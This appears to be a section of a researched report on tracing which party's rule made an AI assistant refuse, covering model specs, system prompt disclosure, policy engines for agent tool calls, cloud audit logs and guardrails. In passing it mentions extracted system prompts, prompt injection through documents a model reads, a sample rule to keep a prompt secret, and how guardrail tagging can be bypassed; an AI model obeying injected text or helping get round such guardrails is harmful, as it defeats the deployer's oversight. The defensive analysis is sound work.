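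A substantive subsection added in October 2026 could make rules harder to trace. It covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want, Newsroom America reported. If a customer tells an assistant with a memory that she worries about taking too many pills, she might get more cautious answers months later. Nobody would have deliberately set that rule, and no settings page would list it.

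Change logs can also lag behind the changes. In an entry dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an update on 10 January had unintentionally reduced how much its GPT-5.2 model thought at the "Extended" setting. The company had by then restored the earlier level. For more than three weeks, an outsider who trusted the documented setting would have been wrong about what was running. This was a performance setting, but a safety setting could change by accident in the same way.

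A deployer can miss a change even when the developer announces it. OpenAI's *Changelog* for firms that build on its models lists a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever version ChatGPT's paying customers currently get. OpenAI updated "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026, will keep updating it regularly, and recommends other names for production use. If a pharmacy used "chat-latest", its assistant could start behaving differently even though the pharmacy's change record showed no edit. OpenAI also released healthcare configurations of four models that day, so an investigator would also need to know which model name the pharmacy's software called.

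Deployers' own guidance can go out of date too. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* explains OpenAI's order of authority to the university's users and links to the Spec of 18 December 2025. UCSF does more than most deployers by pointing users to the developer's rules, but OpenAI has updated the Spec at least twice since that version, so readers who follow the link will see old rules.

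Even a complete set of versions shows only what each party was allowed to do. The Spec allowed the pharmacy to lift the medical default, though the usage policy may have prohibited it. Neither document shows whether the pharmacy did so, or what else its staff typed into the prompt that week. The public version of the Spec is also an incomplete account of the developer's own rules. The October 2025 text warns that the public version may leave out details, and OpenAI mentions non-public policies among the things the model should keep private. OpenAI's earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the section on refusals as intended to cover every reason the company wanted a model to refuse. An investigator could treat any other refusal as a malfunction or another party's rule only if that section were complete.

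### Who publishes system prompts

System prompts would narrow the gap, because they show what somebody configured, but few companies release them. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) gathered 1,309 prompts on 2 July 2025 for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, and only 32 came from official sources. Nine were Anthropic's, from its release notes, and four were from xAI, which publishes the prompts of its Grok model. Seventeen were templates that Microsoft suggests to customers of its Azure cloud, so they don't show what any customer runs. The last two came from code used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The rest of the 1,309 came from popular community collections, including 1,107 prompts for single-purpose chatbots and many that people had extracted from closed products.

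The official prompts are useful because they carry dates. Neumann and colleagues found that, within months, Anthropic's prompts went from allowing sexual and violent fiction within limits to ruling out graphic material. Anyone with both versions can place the change between two dates and attribute it to Anthropic. xAI's public repository is more precise. It dates each edit to the day and shows at least three changes to one Grok prompt within a week in July 2025. OpenAI's release notes give much less information about prompts. The entry for 22 January 2026 reports a new system prompt that makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but does not include the wording.

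Leaked prompts are weaker evidence. Neumann and colleagues checked prompts from open-source products against the code where they could, but this isn't possible for closed products. An extracted prompt may be incomplete, or the model may have invented part of it. At best, it shows what one person's session contained at one moment.

Companies give several reasons for keeping prompts secret. A prompt may contain proprietary methods that a rival could copy. Knowing the wording may also help attackers write text that overrides it and help users get around the safety rules. OpenAI adds that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain that information. This reason seems the strongest, but it applies to few prompts, and not to a pharmacy's instruction about painkillers. The others are weaker than they look because so many prompts have already leaked. The most popular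 collection in the study had about 65,900 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

Secrecy rules can also spread when developers copy sample prompts. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues cite a Microsoft workshop for people building on OpenAI's models, whose sample instructions have the model "respectfully decline" to reveal its prompt because the prompt is "confidential and permanent". A pharmacy engineer who pastes in the sample adopts its secrecy rule, possibly without anyone at the pharmacy having considered it.

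However, Neumann and colleagues point out in *Prompt Governance?* that researchers want access to prompts to evaluate and oversee these systems, and some governments have begun to require or encourage disclosure. Prompts also affect users. People who cannot see the prompt may attribute a choice made by whoever wrote the instructions to the model itself, and then complain to the wrong company.

Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to a rule's text, and much less to the fact that the rule exists, which party set it and when. The pharmacy could tell its customer that its head office has restricted dosing questions since March without helping an attacker or a competitor much. A researcher would find the full prompt more useful, but that information would often be enough for someone with a complaint.

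### What users know and want to know

The second half of *Who Controls the Conversation?* is a survey of 109 people. Respondents read real extracts from prompts and answered questions about the benefits and risks they saw, which values should guide the instructions, and how much they wanted to see or change.

Of the survey's participants, 43.1 per cent knew that system prompts existed, 45 per cent had suspected something of the kind, and only 11.9 per cent had no idea. These figures probably overstate public awareness. The participants used AI a lot, 44 per cent of them at least daily, and rated their knowledge of it at 62 out of 100 on average. The same part of the survey explained what system prompts are, so some of those who "suspected" may have formed the suspicion while taking the survey.

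Some 89 per cent of respondents wanted at least some transparency, though 73 per cent accepted security risks as a valid concern about publishing prompts and 57 per cent accepted the risk of misuse. People tend to favour openness when a survey offers it without a trade-off, so the more specific answers are more informative. Only 27 per cent wanted the full prompt, while 23 per cent preferred a summary. Sixty per cent wanted the information at first use, and 55 per cent wanted it when the system was updated, which amounts to asking for a change record.

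Seventy-nine per cent of participants wanted some form of control, but only 8 per cent wanted to edit the prompt freely. More wanted to set preferences or choose from preset options. Such controls would give users more rules of their own to keep track of.

The survey asked people what they think of system prompts and what they want from them. It did not test whether they could tell a deployer's instruction from a developer's training or a platform's filter, which the pharmacy's customer would need to do. If she has heard of system prompts but not of training or filters, she will probably blame the pharmacy's prompt for a refusal that came from the cloud platform's filter.

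## Policy engines: rules written as code and the record of which one decided

A published rulebook shows which rules the pharmacy may set, but not which ones it has set. Policy engines can supply some of the missing evidence, because an engine's response to a request can include the identifier of the rule that determined the response. Engineers first built such engines to control access to files, payments, medical records and other resources. Microsoft and AWS now offer them for the tools AI agents use.

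### Deciding and enforcing

Programmers often write access rules straight into an application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do list program whose code checks whether someone is an administrator, the list's owner, a reader or an editor before showing the list. An auditor has to read the program to learn the rule, and changing the rule means changing the program. Policy as code avoids both problems by keeping the rules outside the program, which only calls an engine to check whether a request is authorised.

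XACML, a rule language from the standards body OASIS, divides the work further. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) describes large companies in which the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments may each manage part of the security policy, making it "virtually impossible to obtain a consolidated view" of the safeguards in force. To address this, XACML provides a common language and a set of separate components. A policy enforcement point stops each request and carries out the decision made by a policy decision point, which evaluates the rules. Authors write those rules at an administration point, and an information point supplies facts, such as how many days of medicine a customer has left. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published version 3.1 as a recommendation, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024).

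Two newer systems also separate deciding from enforcing. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free, general-purpose engine whose rule language, Rego, can compute almost any answer from structured data. Cedar, which AWS released as open source, is narrower. Each rule permits or forbids a principal (whoever makes the request) to take an action on a resource, under stated conditions. According to the Cedar documentation, the application sends the request to the engine, then performs the operation or returns an error depending on the decision.

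Because of this split, a record of the decision does not prove what happened next. XACML allows four answers: permit, deny, "not applicable" if no rule covers the request, and "indeterminate" if something went wrong. After an indeterminate answer, an enforcement point may allow or block the request, depending on its configuration. The person who configured the enforcement point, rather than any rule, then decided the outcome.

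### Combining rules from several authors

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can now reorder repeat prescriptions by calling a tool. The cloud platform, head office and the app team have each written one rule about it:

```
platform-7   forbid any tool call
             when signed_in == false

office-31    forbid reorder_prescription
             when days_left > 7

app-12       permit reorder_prescription
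             when patient == customer
```

A signed-in customer with twelve days' supply left asks to reorder her own medicine. The platform's rule does not match, because she is signed in. Head office's rule matches and forbids the reorder, but the app team's rule also matches and permits it. The outcome depends on how the engine combines the two matching rules.

"Deny overrides" means that a single denial outweighs any number of permissions, and "permit overrides" means the reverse. With "first applicable", the engine goes down an ordered list and stops at the first rule that matches. XACML offers all of these, as well as "only one applicable", which returns an error if more than one party's policy covers the request.

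| Combining method | Answer | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Deny | office-31 |
| Permit overrides | Permit | app-12 |
| First applicable, head office listed before app team | Deny | office-31 |
| First applicable, app team listed before head office | Permit | app-12 |
| Only one applicable | Indeterminate | None |

The rules and the request are the same in every row, so whoever picks the combining method or the order of the list has also set a rule. In XACML, that is whoever writes the policy set, the file that groups the parties' rules and states how to combine them. In OPA, it is whoever writes the top-level Rego rule. In Cedar, nobody at the pharmacy makes this choice because the language fixes it. One matching "forbid" overrides every "permit", a request with no matching "permit" is denied, and the order of the rules makes no difference. Cutler and colleagues formally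 proved the first two properties.

Deny overrides is the natural choice for safety rules, since otherwise the app team could cancel head office's restriction with one careless permission. But it also lets any party block a harmless request, and no other party can then allow it.

### What the decision record contains

Cedar's procedure for reaching an answer is short enough to give in full:

```
forbids = matching forbid rules
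permits = matching permit rules

if forbids is not empty:      deny,   reasons = forbids
else if permits is not empty: permit, reasons = permits
else:                         deny,   reasons = none
```

The reasons are what Cedar calls the "determining policies". According to the Cedar documentation, every response consists of the decision and this list. For the customer's reorder, the pharmacy could store this record:

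```
time       2026-11-20 21:40:07
request    reorder_prescription, customer 5520
facts      signed_in=true, patient=5520, days_left=12
decision   deny
reasons    office-31
errors     none
revision   9f3c2e1
```

The list of reasons also shows the overlaps that make the "but for" test fail. If the customer had not signed in, the platform's rule and head office's rule would both have matched, and Cedar would have listed both.

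After a denial, the list leaves out any "permit" rules that matched, so it doesn't show whether the request would have succeeded without head office's rule. To find out, the investigator can delete that rule, office-31, from a copy of the rules and run the request again with the saved facts. The result is reliable because Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, rules and data. Here the answer changes to "permit", which shows that the request was denied only because of head office's rule.

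Suppose a customer has three days' supply left, so head office's rule doesn't apply, but the app team deleted app-12 last week while tidying up. No rule matches, so Cedar denies the reorder. According to AWS's *determiningPolicies*, such a default denial has no determining policies, so there is no rule identifier to log. The investigator has to compare versions of the rules to find a "permit" that someone removed or narrowed, or establish that nobody ever wrote one. The engine has no data on who should have written it, because that depends on how the pharmacy divides its work.

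One remedy is to end a first-applicable list with a catch-all rule that has its own identifier and forbids everything else. In Cedar, such a rule would block every request, because "forbid" always overrides "permit".

Errors can produce a more misleading record. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine leaves a rule out of the decision if it fails during evaluation. If the app team renamed "days_left" in its data without updating head office's rule, office-31 would fail on every request and every early reorder would go through. The record would accurately give app-12 as the reason but omit the underlying cause. Cedar's response also lists the rules that failed, so the pharmacy should log those too. Cedar's optional validator, which checks rules against a description of the data, would have caught the mismatch before release.

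XACML's equivalent list is less useful for tracing. A client can ask for the identifiers of the policies that applied, but the feature is optional, and the standard lets an engine respond with every policy currently in force, which would include the deciding rule without singling it out.

OPA's logs are more detailed. These are the fields in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* that matter most for tracing:

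| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| decision_id, timestamp | A unique number for the decision, and its time |
| labels | Which copy of OPA made the decision |
| requested_by | The program that asked, usually as a network address |
| path | The question put to the engine, such as "may this reorder proceed?" |
| input, result | The facts supplied and the answer returned |
| bundles, revision | The packages of rules behind the decision, and the version of each |
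| ids, rule_labels | Identifiers and labels of rules that evaluated successfully |
| erased, masked | Which parts of the entry the operator removed or altered |
| nd_builtin_cache | Results of outside lookups, saved so that someone can replay the decision |

The "ids" and "rule_labels" fields contain data only if the people who wrote the rules added identifiers or labels. A label could name the owner, for example "owner: head office". If a rule's label conflicts with its package's label, OPA logs the rule's. An app-team engineer who copies a head-office rule may also copy its owner label, which would then override a conflicting label on the app team's package. Both fields cover every rule that evaluated successfully, including helper rules that did not determine the decision.

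OPA's operator controls what reaches the log. If the operator masks a password or a patient's name, the entry lists the erased fields. The operator can also write a rule that drops certain decisions, such as every denial, and OPA discards entries above a rate limit if the operator has set one. In both cases the log has no entry for the decision, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the engine never evaluated a request. Masking and dropping rules are also written in Rego, so a pharmacy that keeps them under version control will have a history of their changes.

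### From the rule to the person who wrote it

The pharmacy's record gives a rule, office-31, and a revision, 9f3c2e1. Suppose the pharmacy keeps its rules in Git, the most widely used version-control system, and uses the identifier of a Git commit (a saved change) as the revision. An investigator can open the files exactly as they stood at that commit and ask for the rule's history:

```
history of office-31, up to revision 9f3c2e1

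c41d07a   9 June 2026     author:   J. Lind, app team
                          approver: K. Brandt, app team
          "Rename supply_days to days_left"

7be2f90   14 April 2026   author:   A. Novak, head office
                          approver: M. Osei, chief pharmacist
          "Block reorders with more than 7 days' supply left"
```

Git's standard tool for showing who last changed a line would name Lind, who only renamed a field. Novak wrote the limit, and Osei approved it. The investigator has to read back through the history to find the edit that set the limit, which becomes tedious when there are dozens of entries.

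The author's name on a Git commit comes from a setting on that person's own computer, where anyone can type a different name. A cryptographic signature fixes this if the organisation controls the keys. Git also has no built-in record of approvals. These are usually stored on a code-hosting site such as GitHub, where a colleague reviews a change before it joins the main version, so the pharmacy could lose them if it moved to another host. An administrator may also be able to rewrite history or skip the review. The pharmacy can make the record much stronger by blocking direct changes to the main version and requiring a signature and an approval from the team that owns the folder.

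An approval is better evidence of intent if the approver understood the change. Cedar's analysis tool can help with this. It compares two sets of rules and either shows that they give the same answers or produces a request on which they differ. In one of Cutler and colleagues' examples, someone rewrites the to-do program's rules to stop interns creating lists. The tool finds an intern who could previously see a list of his own lists and no longer can. The analysis took 75.1 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run on every proposed change. If Osei saw the tool's output when she approved the rule, her approval is good evidence that she intended the rule's effects.

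The investigator also needs to know that the engine was running the files in Git. OPA can fetch its rules as a bundle, a compressed archive with a revision label. Whoever builds the bundle can add a list of its files, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and sign the list with a private key. OPA checks the list against the matching public key and refuses to load a bundle that someone has altered. The signature shows that the key's holder released exactly these rules. In many companies the holder is an automated build server, so the signature doesn't show whether Novak or Osei was involved. If the platform, head office and the app team each publish their own bundle under their own key, the signatures identify the party behind each set of rules.

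### Checking whether the author had the authority

Novak could write the rule because she had access to the repository, but most policy engines don't check whether she was entitled to limit reorders. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* (2014), a committee draft, however, lets a policy identify its issuer and has the engine check that issuer's authority before it counts the policy.

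The draft illustrates this with a printer. A trusted policy, which has no named issuer, authorises Carol to make rules about employees using the printer. Carol issues a policy that passes this power to Bob. Bob then issues a policy that lets Alice print, and so does Mallory, whom nobody has authorised. When Alice tries to print, both policies return "permit", and the engine checks whether each can be traced back to the trusted policy. Bob's can, through Carol's, so it counts. Mallory's can't, so the engine discards it. OASIS calls this search "reduction".

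In the pharmacy, a trusted policy could give the chief pharmacist authority over dispensing rules, and she could delegate reorders to Novak's team. A rule on reorders from the marketing department would then have no effect, even if marketing had access to the files. The draft also separates the authority to permit from the authority to deny, so head office could let the app team add restrictions but not relax any, which is roughly how many people think safety rules should work.

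If the engine checks authority using the issuer's role at the time of the request, Novak's rules may lapse when she moves to another department. If it uses the role she held when she issued them, they survive the move. An investigator who doesn't know which setting was on could wrongly conclude that a rule was or wasn't in force.

The check starts from a trusted policy, which the engine accepts without verifying its origin. Someone outside the software has to confirm that the named issuers are genuine. Even a policy that Fred wrote and signed does not take effect until another policy authorises it. OASIS also concedes that a limit on how far people pass authority along cannot be strictly enforced, because someone with access can act on another person's behalf.

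Neither OPA nor Cedar has this check built in. There may never have been much demand for it. In a September 2014 email to the OASIS committee's list, a member who signed as Erik, apparently the profile's editor Erik Rissanen, wrote "I don't see a market demand for it", though "it" may have meant only the change then under discussion. Most organisations get a rougher version of the same protection from review rules on their code-hosting site, which control who may approve a change to a file. How well this works depends on how well the policy rules are divided into folders.

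### Applying the engines to AI agents

An agent's tool call suits a policy engine because it is already structured. The model specifies a named tool and named values, and other software carries out the call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and take the tool call as their basic unit. They want a check on each action instead of broad trust granted at the start, because the person who made the request, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be different.

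Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open source in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit's policy engine intercepts every action before the agent carries it out, and 99 per cent of these checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond. The engine accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML (a simple configuration format), so the pharmacy could carry over its three rules almost unchanged.

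The toolkit's log is less helpful for finding who wrote or approved a rule. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* tells readers to expect auditors to want an account of the agent's actions and of whose authority was behind them. The standard log entry has fifteen fields, including the agent's identity, the action, the outcome and, optionally, the identifier of the rule that matched. It has no field for the rule's version, author or approver. The pharmacy should put the Git revision in the free-form data field, because otherwise "office-31" might mean the April wording or a later one.

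The tutorial's sample code for saving entries to a database stores nine of the fields but omits the matched rule. An engineer who copied it would have a log showing that a tool call failed, but not why. The toolkit links entries with cryptographic hashes to expose tampering, but the hashes can't recover the missing field.

AWS released a managed equivalent on 3 March 2026 as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway checks each of the agent's tool calls against Cedar rules, which security and compliance teams can write without changing the agent's code. This makes authorship clearer because head office's rules are kept separate from the app team's, but the app team may be puzzled by refusals caused by rules that aren't in its own files.

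A rule's conditions can refer to the values in the tool call and to the user's login token, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. A sample rule in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* permits the use of a refund tool only when the user has the role "refund-agent" and the amount is under 200. The service automatically writes each decision to an audit log, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

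Two features of the service could mislead an investigator. A customer can set the gateway to log decisions without enforcing them, which AWS recommends for testing new rules. The log may then show a "deny" for a reorder that went through. Customers can also attach their own code to run before or after a tool call. A restriction in that code isn't a Cedar rule, so it cannot appear among the determining policies.

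Authorship is harder to establish when software writes the rule. The same service turns plain English into Cedar. AWS says it interprets the user's intent, generates candidate rules and validates them. Suppose Osei types "don't let people reorder too early", the software proposes seven days, and Novak glances at the result and commits it. Git will list Novak as the author, although Osei chose the aim and nobody at the pharmacy chose the number. Validation can confirm that the rule is well formed, but not that seven days is what Osei meant. The pharmacy could reduce the problem by saving Osei's sentence next to the generated rule and asking her, rather than another engineer, to approve the number. She would still have to read the rule carefully, and people often approve a plausible default.

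### Which rules fit

The restriction on early reorders suits a policy engine because it compares a number with a limit. "Do not give dosing advice" doesn't, because someone or something has to judge whether a sentence is dosing advice. Of the five rules that could have produced the refusal in the original pharmacy example, only the parent's account restriction could easily be written in the exact form an engine needs, and only if it covered something definite, such as placing an order.

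Vendors get around this by letting rules use a filter's verdict. Microsoft's toolkit has a classifier in its policy engine that assesses an agent's intent. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that AgentCore's policy feature began supporting AWS's content filters in June 2026. The record can then show that a rule blocked the call because the filter returned "harmful". The reason for the filter's verdict is still unclear, and the people who trained the filter strongly influenced the outcome.

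A policy engine that guards tools evaluates only the calls that reach it. If the model replies to the customer "I can't reorder that yet" without trying the tool, the engine receives no request, so it makes no decision and records nothing.

Even exact rules can miss harm that builds up gradually. Five reorders might each pass the check on days of supply but together give one household a dangerous quantity. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulation among the main unsolved problems. They also find that few documented deployments reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let people contest them afterwards.

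The engines are still worth the trouble because exact rules can govern actions such as spending money, opening a medical record or dispensing medicine, where the damage can be hard to undo. A customer who talks the model out of its instructions still cannot get an early reorder, because the gateway compares the same two numbers whatever the customer tells the model. The same holds if a stranger hides instructions in a document that the model reads, although the engine will let through any harmful call that stays within the limits. AI systems are increasingly used to take actions. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act instead of only reading.

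Exact rules are also quick to investigate. If the pharmacy logs the facts, the reasons and the revision, one engineer can probably establish in an afternoon which rule stopped a reorder, who wrote it, who approved it and whether the reorder would otherwise have gone through. The same engineer might spend a month investigating the refusal to state a painkiller's maximum dose and still have only a guess about what caused it.

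## Cloud and AI platform logs: who changed a setting and which guardrail acted

If a platform guardrail blocked the painkiller question, the investigation can go much faster, because cloud companies already keep records and the pharmacy doesn't have to build its own. A log of administrative actions shows who changed a guardrail, and the data returned with each response can show which guardrail acted. These newer records share several weaknesses with the administrative logs that cloud companies kept for years before they served language models.

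### Shared responsibility and inherited rules

Cloud companies share the work of keeping a service safe with their customers, under what they call the shared responsibility model. The cloud company looks after the buildings, machines and software that runs the service, and the customer looks after its data, its settings and the list of people who may change them. The division depends on the service. For example, a customer who rents a bare server has to update the operating system, while one who rents ready-made email doesn't.

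The platform and the customer can share responsibility for a single refusal by a content filter. The platform builds the classifier that scores a question for self-harm, and the pharmacy chooses the score at which to block it. A wrongly blocked question may result from a bad score, a strict threshold or both. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers are also responsible for ensuring their applications comply with the platform's code of conduct. Both parties have duties, but they don't have the same evidence, because the platform holds most of the logs, including some that customers never see.

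Large customers divide responsibility again among their own teams. A company on AWS typically has many accounts arranged in a tree, and each account inherits the policies attached above it, so the pharmacy's app team works under rules it didn't write. AWS lets administrators view the combined policy that applies to any one account.

Because policies are inherited, a change can also be logged in a different account from the one it affects. When head office edits the company-wide policy, AWS logs the edit in head office's account. If the edit makes the assistant start refusing dosing questions, an app-team engineer who searches her own account's log for that day won't find the edit. She can look up the combined policy, but only its current version, so she needs head office's log to learn what applied in March.

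### Who did what, through which role

CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions taken in an account, shows what someone asked the service to do, when and from where. Suppose Novak at head office publishes version 4 of the dosing guardrail. A shortened, invented entry might look like this:

```
eventTime            2026-03-03T10:14:22Z
eventSource          bedrock.amazonaws.com
eventName            CreateGuardrailVersion
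sourceIPAddress      203.0.113.64
userIdentity
  type               AssumedRole
  accountId          111122223333
  arn                .../assumed-role/GuardrailAdmin/session-17
  sessionContext
    sessionIssuer      GuardrailAdmin
    mfaAuthenticated   true
    sourceIdentity     a.novak
```

The type "AssumedRole" means that Novak temporarily took on a role, which is a set of permissions that several people or programs can use, instead of acting under her own name. "GuardrailAdmin" is the role, and "session-17" is a label sent with the request to use it. Only the last field identifies Novak, and AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains that an administrator has to set up its collection first. Without that field, the entry shows only that somebody with the GuardrailAdmin role published version 4.

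Shared roles are probably the most common reason a good log fails to identify a person. An investigator can often find the earlier entry in which somebody took on the role. AWS says the call recorded there can be mapped back to the originating AWS service or the originating user's account. If the entry leads only to an account, the investigator may then need that account's own records. If an automated build server used the role, the investigator has to check the Git history.

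When an outside vendor acts in the pharmacy's account with temporary delegated access, CloudTrail adds a field with the vendor's account number. This shows that a consulting firm changed the guardrail, but not which of its employees did.

Publishing version 4 also doesn't apply it across the company. Someone has to name that version in a policy and attach the policy to the accounts it should cover. CloudTrail records these as separate actions, which different people may have taken, and has no field for why the change was made or who approved it. An investigator who stops at the first entry containing "guardrail" may blame Novak for a decision that someone else made two days later.

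### Chaining the entries together

An administrator with enough access could edit the log itself. A common defence is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 gives a fingerprint of 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

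h(i) = SHA-256(event(i), h(i−1))

Take three invented entries, with the fingerprints cut to four characters and also invented. The starting value h(0) is a fixed string of zeros.

```
event 1   3 March   Novak publishes guardrail version 4
          h(1) = SHA-256(event 1, 0000) = 7c2e

event 2   5 March   Novak applies version 4 company-wide
          h(2) = SHA-256(event 2, 7c2e) = b91a

event 3   9 March   Lind turns off storage of refused questions
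          h(3) = SHA-256(event 3, b91a) = 04d7
```

If someone later changes "Novak" to "Lind" in event 2, a checker who recalculates the fingerprint gets e3f8 instead of b91a, which exposes the edit. The forger could replace b91a with e3f8 in the log, but then event 3's fingerprint would no longer match, because it was calculated partly from b91a. To hide the edit, the forger would have to recalculate every later fingerprint too.

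The chain doesn't protect the end of the log. If Lind deletes event 3 and its fingerprint, events 1 and 2 still fit together and nothing shows that a third entry existed. The chain also doesn't stop the log's owner from editing event 2 and recalculating everything after it, which produces a new chain as consistent as the old one. A checker who wrote down 04d7 on 9 March can detect the change, which the log alone doesn't reveal.

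The pharmacy therefore needs an outsider's help. It could send its latest fingerprint to an auditor every day, or someone else could sign the fingerprints with a key the pharmacy doesn't hold. A signature alone doesn't reveal whether entries were deleted from the end of the log, because the remaining entries still have valid signatures. Sending signed summaries on a fixed schedule helps reveal such deletions. For example, Huawei Cloud (2025) sends one every hour even if nothing happened, so a missing hour stands out.

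CloudTrail also uses signed summaries. Each hour's "digest" lists that hour's log files with their hashes and includes the previous digest's signature, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. The new signature covers the digest's own hash, end time and storage location, as well as the previous signature. The pharmacy's administrator doesn't have the signing key, so they can't forge a replacement. AWS provides a tool that detects edited or deleted files, but notes that it checks only log files that a digest refers to. CloudTrail creates digests by default for new logs set up through the website.

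The files are usually in the customer's own storage, where an administrator may be able to delete them. The checking tool would detect the deletion but couldn't restore the entries. A valid signature shows only that the log hasn't changed since AWS signed it. Someone in a dispute with AWS would want a copy of the fingerprints kept elsewhere, and companies that share a log also need to agree on who holds the keys.

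### What customers could not see in the 2023 Microsoft intrusion

None of this helps if nobody collected the log. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to examine major cyber incidents.

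The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its staff had written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", using that log. Few of the other victims, if any, had paid for the same log.

The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it was a victim. Microsoft then switched on the detailed log but could not supply past entries, because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told the department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but later logs showed that they first gained access on 6 June. The British victims also had no detailed logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify Microsoft's claims about earlier activity.

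Microsoft also lacked records about its own systems. It pursued 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but had no log that showed what happened. In September 2023 it published a probable cause, which customers had no way to check. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

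A pharmacy with a complaint could easily end up in the Commerce Department's position, although the victims weren't trying to trace a safety rule. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, stores prompts and replies in the customer's logs only if the customer has turned that on. If the pharmacy turns on logging after the complaint, the logs will include later refusals but not the one in dispute.

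The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, keep the logs for at least six months and charge nothing extra. It noted that Microsoft had until recently sold such detailed logging as part of a paid package. It also heard that few organisations examined the mailbox log closely, and that smaller ones would struggle to. This limits how useful free logs are for catching intruders, but it matters less for tracing a refusal, because the person complaining can supply the date, time and account to search for.

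### Bedrock: three levels of guardrail on one question

Bedrock's enforced guardrails provide a record of decisions, which CloudTrail's administrative entries lack. Guardrails from the organisation, the account and the individual request apply together, which AWS calls a union, and the strictest setting takes precedence.

Suppose the pharmacy runs its assistant on Bedrock. Head office requires its dosing guardrail everywhere. The online department, which administers the app team's account, requires a list of forbidden words. The app team's own code adds a filter for personal data. The customer asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the three guardrails assess her question:

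| Level | Set by | Version | Origin | Ownership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Head office | 4 | ORGANIZATION_ENFORCED | CROSS_ACCOUNT | Blocks: dosing is a denied topic |
| Account | Online department | 2 | ACCOUNT_ENFORCED | SELF | No match |
| Request | App team | DRAFT | REQUEST | SELF | No match |

The version, origin and ownership columns use fields from AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails*, which describes the information AWS can attach to each assessment. An engineer can see from the first row that the refusal came from a rule outside her team's control. Rewriting her own filter won't help, because the union rule works like "deny overrides" in policy engines, so she has to persuade head office if she wants the assistant to answer.

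A guardrail's origin and ownership fields can identify different parties. If head office shares a guardrail and the app team chooses to name it in its requests, the origin is REQUEST and the ownership is CROSS_ACCOUNT. Head office wrote the rule, and the app team decided to apply it. A pharmacy needs both fields to know whom to ask about the rule's wording and whom to ask about its use.

The fields identify accounts, not people. The guardrail's full address contains the twelve-digit number of the account that owns it, so the investigator knows which account's CloudTrail log to search for the creation of version 4. From that log entry she can identify the GuardrailAdmin role and, if the pharmacy collects source identities, Novak.

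AWS has also changed GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, to handle overlapping guardrails. GuardDuty used to record a single guardrail with each finding, but *BedrockGuardrailDetails* now marks that field as deprecated in favour of a list.

The record may be incomplete because all of these fields are optional in the response. The version can also be "DRAFT", as in the app team's row, and a draft's wording can change while the label stays the same. An organisation-level guardrail doesn't have this second problem, because AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* requires a numbered version that belongs to the company's central account.

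"No match" is ambiguous too, because the guardrail may have checked only part of the input. An administrator can have a guardrail check everything or, if the calling software has tagged some passages, only those. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends the second option only when the administrator trusts the callers to tag the right content. If the app team's code tags a product description but not the customer's question, head office's guardrail is in force but never checks the question. This setting is easy to get wrong. In a January 2026 draft of its tutorial, AWS advised administrators to ignore tags so that other accounts couldn't bypass the guardrail, but the sample policy for that step honoured them.

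Administrators can also include particular models in a rule or exclude them from it. If head office's rule covers only named models and the app team switches to one it doesn't name, the rule stops applying even though nobody edited it. The investigator would have to notice the change of model in the app team's files.

A typing mistake can cause refusals that look like the result of a safety rule. According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, a malformed guardrail identifier in a policy makes every Bedrock call fail across the organisation the policy covers. If the pharmacy's app shows "I can't help with that" whenever a call fails, customers will see a refusal that nobody intended. CloudTrail can raise an alert about the invalid policy, and the time of the alert should match when the complaints began.

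### Azure: filters that customers can tighten but not switch off

Microsoft's Azure cloud rates text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each as safe, low, medium or high severity. The default blocks medium and high in both questions and answers. Any customer can set the filter to block low severity as well, or to block only high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn blocking off.

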